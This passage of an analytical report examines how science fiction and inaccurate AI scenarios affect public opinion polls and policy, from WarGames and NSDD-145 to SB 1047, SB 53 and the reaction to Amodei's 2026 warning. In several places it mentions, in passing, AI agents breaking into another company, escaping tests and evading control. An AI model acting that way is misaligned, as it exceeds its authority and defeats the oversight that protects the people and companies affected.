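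Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the most devoted viewers were even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first. When people explained their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons. Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans' dislike of these weapons comes mainly from legitimate worries about the weapons themselves.

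That conclusion is probably right about the slogan, but the experiment is weaker evidence about films. A list of titles is a weak reminder, and a comparison between two groups of 500 can easily miss a difference of five percentage points. Nearly everyone in the sample had also grown up with *The Terminator* or jokes about it, so the researchers had no group of Americans unfamiliar with the idea.

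The result for heavy viewers may mean that films made them wary of armed machines, or that people who already distrust such machines enjoy films about them. The order of the questions was random, so prior distrust can't explain why the reminder strengthened heavy viewers' opposition. However, that effect was found in a small part of an already modest sample.

Later research has the same difficulty with cause and effect. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, used a nationally representative survey to study how Americans describe AI. Some described it as social progress and others as a Pandora's box, a source of trouble that nobody can contain once it is opened. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention each idea. The news may have given them both ideas, but people who already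 think a lot about AI also read more about it.

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction such as *The Hunger Games*. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce trust in government, though many people assume they do. The experiments weren't about AI, but they suggest that researchers who measure only fear could miss other effects of a film about machines.

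### Why people reach for fiction

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. It often works, because common events are usually easier to remember. It fails when an event is memorable for some other reason. For example, a person who has just watched news of a plane crash may overestimate the danger of flying.

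No machine has ever caused a worldwide catastrophe, so anyone who tries to think of an example will probably think of a film. Drezner, who studies international politics, makes this argument about AI in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* and applies it to experts as well as the public. For example, Ian Hogarth, who co-wrote an annual report on the state of AI, referred to *Jurassic Park* in a newspaper essay about the race to build "God-like AI". Drezner is surprised that people don't mention *The Terminator* more often.

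J. Furman Daniel III and Paul Musgrave think people build "synthetic experiences" out of fiction, which then affect how they understand the real world. In a passage that Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Tom Clancy novels shaped American foreign policy* (2018) quotes, they reject the idea that audiences discard the fiction in a story and keep the facts. If they are right, a viewer who knows that Skynet is invented might still come away believing that a computer on a network can launch missiles. Technical errors could plausibly spread this way, but we can't tell from the theory how often they do.

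The availability heuristic, judging danger by how easily one can imagine it, could also make people underestimate some dangers. Few people can picture a warning system that combines its sensors badly, or a public that slowly loses influence over its government, because no famous film is about either.

### Many dystopias, few good futures

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, designed their study to separate the futures people imagine from the ones they expect. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or technology, half in 2021 and 2022 and half in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student really expected to happen.

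Students readily described bad futures, including uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. They often just named a film and assumed that the interviewer knew the plot. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them still mentioned it.

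They found good futures much harder to imagine. Most answers were short and general, such as better healthcare, or described slightly improved versions of existing things, such as robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They worry that people who can't describe a future they want will find it hard to argue for one in politics.

Most of the students, though, thought that science fiction exaggerated real problems. Only two thought it highly realistic, and only six thought it entirely unrealistic. They tended to place the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away, which made them less urgent. Students in the later interviews, who had used ChatGPT and similar programs, relied less on films and talked more about false information, jobs and unfair decisions.

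A few students found the films too negative and became more positive about AI in reaction. Vicsek and Pinter also conclude that a real concern may seem less credible because it resembles a film. An inaccurate story could then do harm by making people too calm, since someone used to dismissing Skynet may also dismiss a report of agents escaping from a test.

Interviews with sixty students in one city can't show how common any of this is, and older people may have different films in mind. The interviews are more useful for showing how someone can repeat a plot fluently without believing it, so counting mentions of *The Terminator* would overestimate how many people expect killer robots.

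In interviews for an earlier study, *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022), 25 scholars blamed existing stories more directly. They complained that stories presented AI as either a threat or a solution to everything, and one spoke of a "story crisis". The scholars thought these stories misled the public, but the study didn't test any members of the public. Chubb and colleagues want more realistic stories about everyday uses of AI, whereas Vicsek and Pinter want more ambitious visions of a good society, because their students could already imagine improvements to everyday products such as vacuum cleaners.

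### Which dangers the public puts first

Machine takeover is a common theme in films about AI, but in most polls it ranks well below false information, privacy and jobs among people's concerns. This suggests that films don't determine what people fear.

In June 2025, 63% of Americans were very concerned about deepfakes (misleading AI-made video and audio) and 16% about AI ending the human race (YouGov, 2025). YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* found that in March 2026, 84% were at least somewhat concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, but 41% about a technology ending human life.

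Lists like these depend on what the pollster chooses to include. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* let people answer in their own words, and the most common theme was job losses, followed by misinformation and the difficulty of knowing what is true.

Travis M., in *What’s scaring people about AI?*, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate 16 concerns after reading a description of each. The seven highest were:

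1. misinformation, including deepfakes
2. scams and manipulation
3. control by authoritarian governments
4. loss of jobs
5. concentration of power
6. autonomous weapons, which the survey called "slaughterbots"
7. handing more and more control to AI systems

The top three concerns scored clearly higher than nearly all the others, but the rest scored so closely that their order means little. The seventh concern is closer to gradual loss of influence than to a robot uprising. The ratings may also depend on how the concerns were described, as some descriptions gave vivid examples, such as criminals cloning a child's voice to demand money from a parent.

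CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so autonomously. This ranking is close to that of many expert threat models, which put misuse ahead of loss of control in the near term.

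The share of people who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on the question asked. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had people pick likely causes of extinction from a list. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey for the magazine *The Argument* that asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction from AI was likely. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a poll that asked about the level of risk.

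| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2025 | AI or robots are among the three likeliest causes of human extinction | 16% |
| Jain, May and June 2026 | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| YouGov, June 2025 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
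| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

A campaigner could truthfully quote either 16% or 73%. In the poll with the 16% figure, nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid. The two highest figures come from September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's warning. Those events may explain part of the difference, but nobody asked the same question in all five polls.

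The voters in Jain's survey also didn't seem to act on their fear. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. Perhaps they felt that nothing could be done, or perhaps they agreed with an alarming statement when a pollster read it out and then returned to everyday concerns such as prices. Either way, the finding that 27% expect extinction is better evidence of how people answer a survey question than of what they fear from day to day.

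### Changes over time

Asking the same question from year to year gives better evidence of change. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. The rise came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when people were both trying the product and reading warnings about it, so the poll can't separate the effects of the two. The figure was no higher after three more years of alarming stories, although the latest survey predates the warnings of September 2026.

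Worry about extinction has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups could see the same films, so films are unlikely to explain the difference. The two groups may follow different news sources, or be influenced by different politicians they trust.

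### What people want done

The public is clearer about what it wants done than about what it fears. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In the October poll reported by Fortune, 64% said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

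People with very different fears can make these same broad demands. A voter worried about faked videos and one worried about stolen launch codes can both support safety standards. "Human control" might mean that a person approves each missile strike, or that a person answers the phone at the bank.

A wrong story is more likely to matter when people have to choose between specific measures. Someone who believes that AI could start a nuclear war by stealing codes would want stronger encryption. Specialists worry about false alarms and bad advice, which call for independent sensors and more time to decide. The polls include almost no questions this detailed, so they can't show whether the public would choose the wrong remedy.

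### The effect of accuracy

None of these studies compares a technically wrong story with an accurate one about the same danger. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines, so accurate and inaccurate accounts of extinction would have been grouped together. Young and Carpenter varied a phrase and a reminder. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, varied how a text framed AI and which pictures appeared beside it, then asked people whether they supported developing, funding or banning the technology. A frightening or cheerful picture can appear beside either an accurate or an inaccurate article.

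Accuracy may therefore make no difference to what readers fear. An accurate story might even frighten them more, because it would be harder to dismiss as a film plot, or the extra steps and obstacles in it might reassure them. Research on correcting false news is related, but it measures what happens after people learn that a story was wrong, and most readers of a wrong story never find out.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could write two articles about an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, with the same length, tone and number of victims. One would contain the error that a single break-in could black out the country. In the other, the attackers would spend months getting into many separate companies, and engineers would restore power by hand. A third article could contain a reassuring error, such as the claim that nobody can reach a power station over the internet. Readers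 would divide a fixed budget between several defences, which would show whether the error changed their choices as well as their fear. The researchers could ask again a month later to see whether any effect lasted.

The effect might be small, so the experiment would need many readers. Suppose the error changed the average answer by 0.1 on a five-point scale, less than half the effect of the extinction headlines. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 2,000 readers per article, assuming a standard deviation of 1.1, which is typical for such scales. An experiment with three articles would need about 6,000 people, a little over half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

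## Have inaccurate scenarios changed laws, budgets and official attention?

An official who believes an inaccurate story about AI can base a law or a budget on it. But officials also mention films and then do what their specialists had already advised, so a remark about *The Terminator* in a speech is weak evidence that the film influenced policy.

A scenario has distorted policy if it was technically wrong, officials relied on it, and they directed the resulting measure or money at something experts would not have chosen based on their threat models. Inaction can also count, when officials reject a sound warning because they misunderstand it.

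It is usually hardest to prove that officials relied on the story. A president may watch a film in July and sign an order in October, but staff may have been drafting the order since the spring. A memo or a participant's account that connects the film to the order is better evidence than the dates. Where the money went needs a separate check, because an inaccurate story can still lead to a sensible measure.

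### *WarGames* and the directive of 1984

The best-documented case involves the film *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager dials into a military computer, mistakes it for a games company's machine and nearly starts a world war. President Ronald Reagan saw it at Camp David on June 4, the day after its release. Four days later, he described the plot to officials and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on the security of the government's communications and computers. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies* combines the memories of people involved with excerpts from *Dark Territory* (2016),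 a history by the journalist Fred Kaplan.

The film is wrong about nuclear launches, because its military has replaced missile crews with a computer, but its depiction of breaking into military computers by telephone was sound. The screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, who told them that military staff left connections open so that they could work from home at weekends. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that Ware had warned the Defense Department about break-ins for years and that officials had ignored him.

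Kaplan writes that Reagan's question set off the memos, studies and working groups that led to the directive. A declassified draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), partly supports this account. Its routing sheet, dated September 7, records that a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small working group, which first met on August 29, just under 12 weeks after Reagan's question. The group's stated task was to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The NSA had prepared a draft that also covered computers, and the CIA official who filled in the sheet noted that this "significantly changes the scope".

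Neither the draft nor the sheet mentions the film. The film may explain why computers came into a directive about telecommunications, but there are other possible reasons. The NSA stood to gain a larger role, and that same summer Americans learned that young hackers from Milwaukee, calling themselves the 414s, had got into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and at a cancer hospital. The reason stated in the final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), is that the distinction between communications and computer systems had begun to disappear.

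The directive doesn't follow the film's plot, however much the film contributed to it. The White House described the threat as mainly foreign intelligence services, and added that terrorists and criminals could use the same methods. The directive created a steering group and a committee, and put the NSA's director in charge of assessing the government's systems and reviewing agencies' security budgets every year. A report by Congress's auditors, GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), called the directive a positive step. The film's plot was loose, but it drew the president's attention to a real weakness. The case fails the test for distortion because the directive ordered the kind of work Ware had wanted.

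Some retellings credit the film with much more. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the screenwriters, told MEL Magazine that both superpowers afterwards took more of their systems offline and put more humans in the loop. The published text of NSDD-145 requires neither. The magazine also reports that privacy concerns prevented the security committee from ever forming, but it did form, and by October 1986 the new structure had produced the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*. Because of privacy concerns, Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, led Congress in passing a law that denied the NSA control over the security of civilian computers. That dispute was about who should protect the computers, so a more accurate film would not have settled it.

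Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with Reagan, denies that films shaped the president's views on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. He says Reagan had formed those views long before. This is compatible with Kaplan's account, since a film can prompt a question about computers without changing those views.

### The first federal hacking law

Congress was working on computer crime in the same months, and *WarGames* may have done some harm to that work. Bankston recalls that committees watched clips from the film at their hearings and that someone described it as a realistic picture of the threat. In October 1984 Congress passed its first law against hacking, which made it a felony to gain unauthorised access to classified information on a computer, and a misdemeanour to do the same with information held by the federal government or financial institutions.

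Two years later the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, found in *Computer Crime* (1986) that the hacker issue was "frequently blown out of proportion". Nearly all security experts agreed that employees authorized to use a computer did far more damage than outsiders who broke in. Many of the famous break-ins had caused little damage, and better passwords would have stopped some of them. Yet William Hughes, who sponsored the law, had based it on trespass.

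This is the case in which an inaccurate story came closest to distorting the law. Legislators used the film as evidence, the film exaggerated the danger from teenage outsiders, and the law concentrated on outsiders. But the idea of such a law was older than the film. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a bill in 1977, after auditors counted 69 computer crimes affecting federal programmes, with losses of over $2 million. The hearings also dealt with real hackers. *Attacks on computers*, a 1984 summary from Los Alamos, mentions several days of testimony about the 414s and others, and six House bills in 1983 alone.

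The law was also less one-sided than its reputation suggests. It covered people, including some dishonest employees, who had permission to use a computer but used it for purposes outside that permission. The film probably affected the law's timing and emphasis more than its existence, and Congress partly corrected the emphasis within two years by adding offenses for fraud and damage in 1986.

### *Mission: Impossible* and the 2023 order

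There is a similar story about President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Boak and O'Brien (2023) report in *Biden signing new AI order* that Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the opening minutes, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched the film with Biden and said that "if he hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI", it would have given him plenty more to worry about.

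Reed's "if" is important, because Biden was already concerned about AI before the film came out in July 2023. He had discussed it with critics of the industry in San Francisco in June. His science advisers devoted two meetings to the subject, and his Cabinet discussed it at two more. Boak and O'Brien report that in these months he was impressed by fake pictures of himself and his dog, and by software that could imitate a voice from three seconds of audio. He worried that scammers would use such voices to telephone older people.

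The order's contents match the briefings more closely than they match the film. Developers of the most powerful models had to share safety test results with the government. The Commerce Department was to write guidance on labelling AI-made material, and other provisions dealt with privacy, civil rights, consumers and workers. None of these provisions depends on the film's conscious machine or hijacked submarine. The film may have added some urgency, but Reed's remark doesn't connect it to any provision. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

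### Promises of human control over nuclear weapons

Nuclear policy seems a likely place to find the influence of films. Hays writes that popular culture does more than briefings to shape how most people, including many policymakers, picture nuclear command. This is an experienced observer's judgement rather than a measurement. He gives Reagan as an example of a senior official. Reagan was reportedly still depressed days after seeing *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war.

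In 2024 the United States took two steps that look like responses to Skynet. In November, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December, Congress included a statement of policy in its annual defence act. Hays quotes section 1638, under which AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, checks on messages from commanders, and the requirement that people act to carry out a president's decision.

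Neither step shows signs of a technical error. A forged message is a real concern, and specialists also want people to carry out the order. The American commitment also predates the recent wave of AI stories. In its nuclear review of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop".

Policy on AI and nuclear weapons may neglect the dangers that specialists put first, which arise before the president decides anything. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision, and the three safeguards in section 1638 mostly concern what happens afterwards. The Pentagon's promise is broader because it covers actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it. Fear of machines that launch missiles might explain why politicians concentrate on the final order, but so might diplomacy, since two rivals can agree far more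 easily on one sentence about human control than on rules for each other's radar software.

### The harms named in recent AI laws

Legislators who write a law about catastrophic AI risks have to say which catastrophes they mean, so their definitions can be compared directly with expert threat models.

| Measure | What happened to it | Harms it names |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes a model commits with little human oversight; similar harms |
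| California's SB 53 | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from help with such weapons, from cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful oversight, or from a model that evades control |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, with changes that brought it closer to SB 53 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from such weapons or from crimes a model commits without meaningful human intervention |
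| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Companies may sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act | Such weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation |

The table closely resembles the lists in the companies' safety frameworks. Like those lists, it omits the popular scenarios about launch codes and robot armies. SB 53's entry on a model that evades control is the most like a film. When California passed the law, the evidence for that danger came from tests, and OpenAI's agents had not yet broken into another company.

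Legislators made at least one technical mistake and corrected it through the ordinary amendment process. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down their models. Developers of open-weight models objected that they couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers, so the bill's author limited the requirement to copies the developer controls.

Newsom's reason for the veto was also partly technical. The bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and he argued that smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous.

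In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026), the law scholar Boine makes a related criticism of the EU's AI Act, which Boine sees as combining two stories. Officials began drafting the act after scandals about biased algorithms, such as an Amazon recruitment tool that marked down women's CVs and a Dutch system that wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. The act accordingly has strict rules for AI in hiring, credit and policing. Then ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. Legislators had little evidence yet about general-purpose models, so they turned to researchers who feared that ever larger models would become dangerous, and they adopted a threshold based on size. The act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

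Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or lover, can fall outside both sets of rules, because they aren't used to hire or police anyone and their models may be far below the threshold. Boine describes a 14-year-old who became romantically attached to a chatbot and killed himself after it encouraged him to do so. The gap is partial, because the act also bans some manipulative systems and those that exploit a user's age.

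This looks more like an omission than a distortion. The amount of computation used in training is a crude measure of danger, but using it isn't a technical error like those in the botnet stories. Nor did the threshold replace an existing draft rule about chatbots. Boine infers the stories' influence from the law's structure and history, without evidence such as legislators' explanations of their votes.

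### Do extreme scenarios crowd out present harms?

Boine's example raises the possibility that warnings about extinction distract parliaments and agencies from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that headlines about extinction make readers care less about present harms, but they didn't study these institutions.

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It claimed that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) develops this into a theory. It argues that companies make promises and threats about a distant future, which nobody can check in the present. This uncertainty keeps investors interested for longer than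 ordinary hype would, and it makes the companies look like the natural guardians of humanity's future and elected governments look too slow to matter.

Price, a philosopher, replies that governments can and should deal with both kinds of risk. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price argues that a technology that might kill everyone should have to meet at least that standard. Anyone who dismisses the concern would then need to be extremely sure that it is wrong. Price also objects to attacks on the scientists' motives, since people who dislike a warning often find fault with whoever gave it.

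The principle is a sound reason to investigate, but a government can't use it to decide which measure to adopt, and it doesn't excuse errors in the steps of a scenario. A government that takes a risk seriously can still choose the wrong protection if it misunderstands how the harm would happen. Price also doesn't try to show that attention to one risk leaves enough for the other.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic cautiously supported the amended version and later endorsed SB 53. If talk of catastrophe were mainly a way to avoid regulation, it worked badly in California, where it led to rules specifically for the largest developers. It may still help companies in other ways, such as by making their products look powerful to investors, though a warning that benefits a company can also be true.

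Lawmakers have often dealt with both sets of harms at once. Biden's order covered both safety tests and civil rights. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots. In the EU, the rules on present harms came first, and legislators kept them in the act when they added the others. Britain is a possible counterexample. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Extinction scenarios are an unlikely explanation, however, because the new focus was on crime and national security, including fraud and child abuse.

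### Do they lead to needless regulation?

Opponents of regulation make nearly the reverse complaint. City Journal, a magazine published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, accuses the "AI safety community" of turning science fiction into a policy agenda. Its main example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which an AI system kills most people with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. The magazine argues that activists used such stories, along with hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, to influence Biden's order and promote SB 1047.

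Critics of the technology industry say extreme scenarios weaken regulation, while City Journal says they produce it. They can't both be right about the main effect in the same place, but they could both be partly right if the stories lead to more rules for the largest models and fewer on bias or working conditions.

The magazine's example, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025, a year and a half after Biden's order and half a year after the veto of SB 1047, so it influenced neither. Earlier scenarios may have influenced them. But to show that they distorted policy, a critic would have to name a provision that rests on a technical error, and the article doesn't discuss the bills' individual provisions.

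The City Journal article includes estimates by Will Rinehart, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, that companies spend between $4 billion and $177 billion complying with existing rules, and that a single federal reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours. The upper spending estimate is 44 times the lower one, so the true cost is very uncertain. The figures also exclude the measures that the article attributes to extreme scenarios, such as limits on AI research. They show that rules in general can be expensive, and that fixed costs are hardest on small companies. SB 53 avoids much of that problem by reserving its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

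The argument is stronger for measures that are hard to undo. People tend to prefer existing arrangements, so a legislature that adopted a moratorium because of a false scenario might keep it even after the error was discovered. Licensing could likewise protect large companies from new competitors. Legislators can reduce this risk with expiry dates and regular reviews, which do little harm if the danger turns out to be real. Price's principle favours some precaution here, but the drawbacks of each precaution still matter when several are available.

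The article's other main claim, that AI progress was slowing, was wrong. A government that had relied on it would have been unprepared for the models of 2026. Reassuring errors can misdirect policy too, and they are harder to trace because they usually lead governments not to write laws they otherwise would have.

### Money, staff and measured evidence

The AI story linked to the largest sums is about a race, not a catastrophe. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called its victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Boine traces the comparison through magazine articles and an official American commission to the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a $280 billion package that included $52 billion in subsidies for making computer chips.

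Boine argues that the Cold War story made some policies seem natural and others naive. China's 2017 AI plan never mentioned the United States, and several countries were publishing such plans at the time. But Congress also had supply-chain reasons to subsidise chips. A shortage had stopped car factories during the pandemic, and most advanced chips came from one company in Taiwan. Those concerns alone might have justified much the same spending.

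A smaller example, from Britain, relates more closely to catastrophe. On April 13, 2023, the *Financial Times* published Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI", which referred to *Jurassic Park*. Eleven days later the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models, and in June it made Hogarth the chair. The essay may have helped him get the job, but officials can hardly have planned and funded a taskforce in that time because of it. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Funding based on expert threat models would have gone to much the same work.

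Individual cases can't show how often officials follow wrong stories, and the academic work on AI narratives mostly interprets texts. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare people who fear extinction, people who want to speed AI up, and critics who stress present harms. They argue that all three camps treat the future as more settled than it is, which leaves governments with fewer options to consider. They chose one manifesto for each camp, so the comparison shows what the camps believe but doesn't measure any effect on law. They also describe Bakiner's (2023) larger study of 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act, which found that different groups framed the problem in conflicting ways. This shows what people told officials, but the officials may have ignored much of it.

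A better study would count the hours of debate, money and staff devoted to each kind of harm each year, and compare the changes with the dates of major warnings. The researchers would have to report totals as well as shares, because the two can support opposite claims about whether extinction has crowded out present harms. Suppose a committee holds 10 hearings on AI in one year, all about present harms, and 30 the next, of which 10 are about extinction. The share devoted to present harms falls from 100% to 67%, but the number of hearings on them doubles from 10 to 20.

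Researchers couldn't detect technical errors from counts alone, even good ones. They would also have to check what the speakers said about access routes and obstacles, and whether any mistake ended up in the text of a law. They would look for episodes like the dispute over shutting down open-weight models in SB 1047.

### The response to Amodei's warning

The response to Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay is an unusually clear example of how politicians react to a dramatic scenario. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within hours OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined Amodei's call for a slowdown. Some lawmakers thought the call too weak, and *'Hit the Brakes'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports demands for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence.

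These lawmakers could have made such demands without believing in the botnet. The essay described other dangers too, and many politicians had wanted stricter rules for years. A liability law would make companies pay for many kinds of harm, whether or not a swarm could take over the internet. It would take more evidence to show that the essay's most questionable sentence led to these proposals.

President Trump responded two days later, on September 14, on his social network. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and described the hoax as a belief that AI would destroy the world and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities" (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). He compared it with warnings about climate change. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. *I am the Hoax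 Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how personal the dispute had become. A week later, he again assured people that robots would not be attacking them soon (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026).

Amodei warned about software, and part of his warning rested on a real break-in. Even the shortened version in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* was about rogue agents on the internet. The president instead described robots marching in the streets, as in a film. It is easy to reassure people about that, because they can see it isn't happening, but the reassurance has no bearing on whether an AI company can detect agents that are breaking into other companies.

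This could be the opposite kind of distortion, in which a film-like image leads an official to dismiss a sound warning. It meets part of the test, since the image was wrong and the weaknesses that OpenAI's agents exploited were real. But it is again hard to show that the official relied on the image. The president had other reasons for opposing a slowdown, mainly that the United States must not lose the AI race to China, according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026). Someone with that view would probably have rejected an accurate warning too, so the robots may have helped him present the decision without being the reason for it.

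In 1983 officials nearly dismissed a sound question from Reagan because it was based on the plot of a film. Kaplan describes defence experts trying not to smirk while Reagan retold *WarGames* and asked whether it could really happen. Vessey didn't know, so he had his staff find out.

The president's position changed within weeks. The Washington Examiner reported that on October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but Bloomberg also quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". The taskforce followed Amodei's essay, a rise in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, and several polls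 that showed wide public concern, and any of these could have prompted it.

The federal government's most forceful recent action against an AI company's models came before the essay. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on July 1, according to the legal publication Lawfare. An executive order that month had also called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to top models.

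Reports up to early December describe no federal law that slows AI development. One binding rule took effect on November 19. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Congress was considering further chip controls in its annual defence bill. These measures address competition with China and would do little to stop an American company's AI agents from escaping a test.

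## How have people who warn about AI handled scenarios?

In posts in September 2026, Jacob Coxon told a huge audience that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he didn't explain how. He admitted on X that he needed to "work on" this, and added, in a remark that ABC News reported, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios."

When people warn of a disaster that has never happened, listeners have nothing to picture or check unless the warning includes a concrete story. But critics can attack the story's details, and one bad detail may discredit the rest. Sharp (2026) made both kinds of criticism in *Some of All Fears*, listing practical obstacles to an AI-made plague, a nuclear launch and a collapse of the banks, then calling the fears of AI leaders "vague and unfalsifiable".

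Sharp's reassurances have gaps too. The difficulty of refining nuclear material wouldn't stop an AI system from setting off existing weapons. Offline backups could save a bank's records, but they wouldn't keep payments running during an attack.

### Declining to be specific

Several journalists thought Coxon had wasted the attention he got. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no occasion when a company had ignored warning signs. Forlini quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected "terrible policy" to follow. Forlini also thinks the posts spread so far partly because OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, which gave readers a real example of what could go wrong.

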